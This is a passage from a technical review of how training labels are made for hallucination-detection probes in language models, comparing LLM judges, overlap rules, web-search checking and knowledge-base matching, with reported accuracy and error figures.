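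The main probes were trained on the judge's labels alone, so their results don't test the combination. The best probe, a small transformer that took all the layers as input, had an AUROC of 0.858 on held-out answers, compared with 0.744 for a simple network on averaged activations. But Mistral also labelled the held-out answers, and nobody checked its labels, so these scores measure agreement with Mistral. Similarity to the reference answers hardly predicted Mistral's verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.42, which raises doubts about at least one of the two signals.

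The human check by Fonseca and colleagues gives better evidence for combining signals. They also tested an overlap rule, which labelled an answer by how closely its words and meaning matched the reference text. The judge and the rule disagreed on half of the 200 checked answers, so exactly one of them was right each time. The judge made 27 errors in total and the rule made 81. Both were therefore wrong on four of the 100 answers where they agreed, while the judge was wrong on 23 of the 100 where they disagreed.

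Keeping only the labels on which both methods agree would therefore reduce the error rate from 13.5% to 4% in this sample, even though the rule is a poor labeller by itself. The two methods seem to have disagreed on roughly one answer in seven in the full training data. At that rate, about 7% of the judge's labels would be wrong, and filtering would improve them less. Filtering would also remove a disproportionate number of the difficult answers that a probe needs in its training data. The same filter could work for distant supervision by keeping a positive label only if a judge agrees that the sentence states the relation.

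### Checking claims by web search

Long answers often contain claims that no reference text covers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a method that uses web search to find invented entities in a model's answer and labels their tokens. Linear probes trained on these labels did far better than methods based on the model's uncertainty, and the method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes also detected wrong answers to math problems, although they were trained only on entities. In ordinary prose, the start and end of an entity are hard to determine, so a token can get the wrong label even when the search result is right.

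In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the checkable claims in answers from Gemma 3 12B, then search the web to decide whether each was supported. One probe learned to locate the claims and another to classify them. Further probes learned to grade Gemma's attempts to correct or retract its errors. These probes cost about a ninetieth as much per attempt as the grader they imitated, and a researcher pays for the grader's labels only once, during training.

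Web search can cover recent events and facts that no database lists. But when a search finds nothing, the entity may be invented or merely obscure. Assuming it is invented every time would mislabel true claims about little-known people, much as gaps in a database do. People who check search labels by hand should therefore compare the error rates for famous and obscure entities.

### Where database labels are still useful

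Judges and web search are now more common than database matching for grading what models write. These methods can be used to accept a paraphrase, check a claim that has no triple in the database, and label one wrong name in a long answer.

Natural errors are also harder to detect than false statements written on purpose. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of detector on several datasets. Its F-score was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a language model had deliberately written the false answers, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of errors that models had made on their own. False statements made by swapping the object of a triple are artificial too, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a probe will catch a model's own mistakes.

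Databases still have an advantage for studying stored facts, because the triple supplies the right answer and there is no sentence to judge. They also make it easy to find thousands of subjects for the same relation. A saved copy of the database gives the same labels every time, while labels from proprietary judges are harder to reproduce, as Chen and colleagues note.

Matching is still useful for very large collections because it is cheap. Running a judge on all 11 million matches in T-REx would be expensive, but a researcher could match everything first and have the judge check only the sentences chosen for training.

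The triple can also serve as the judge's reference answer. A judge given the triple for Hubble's birthplace can accept "a small town in Missouri", which exact matching against "Marshfield" would reject.
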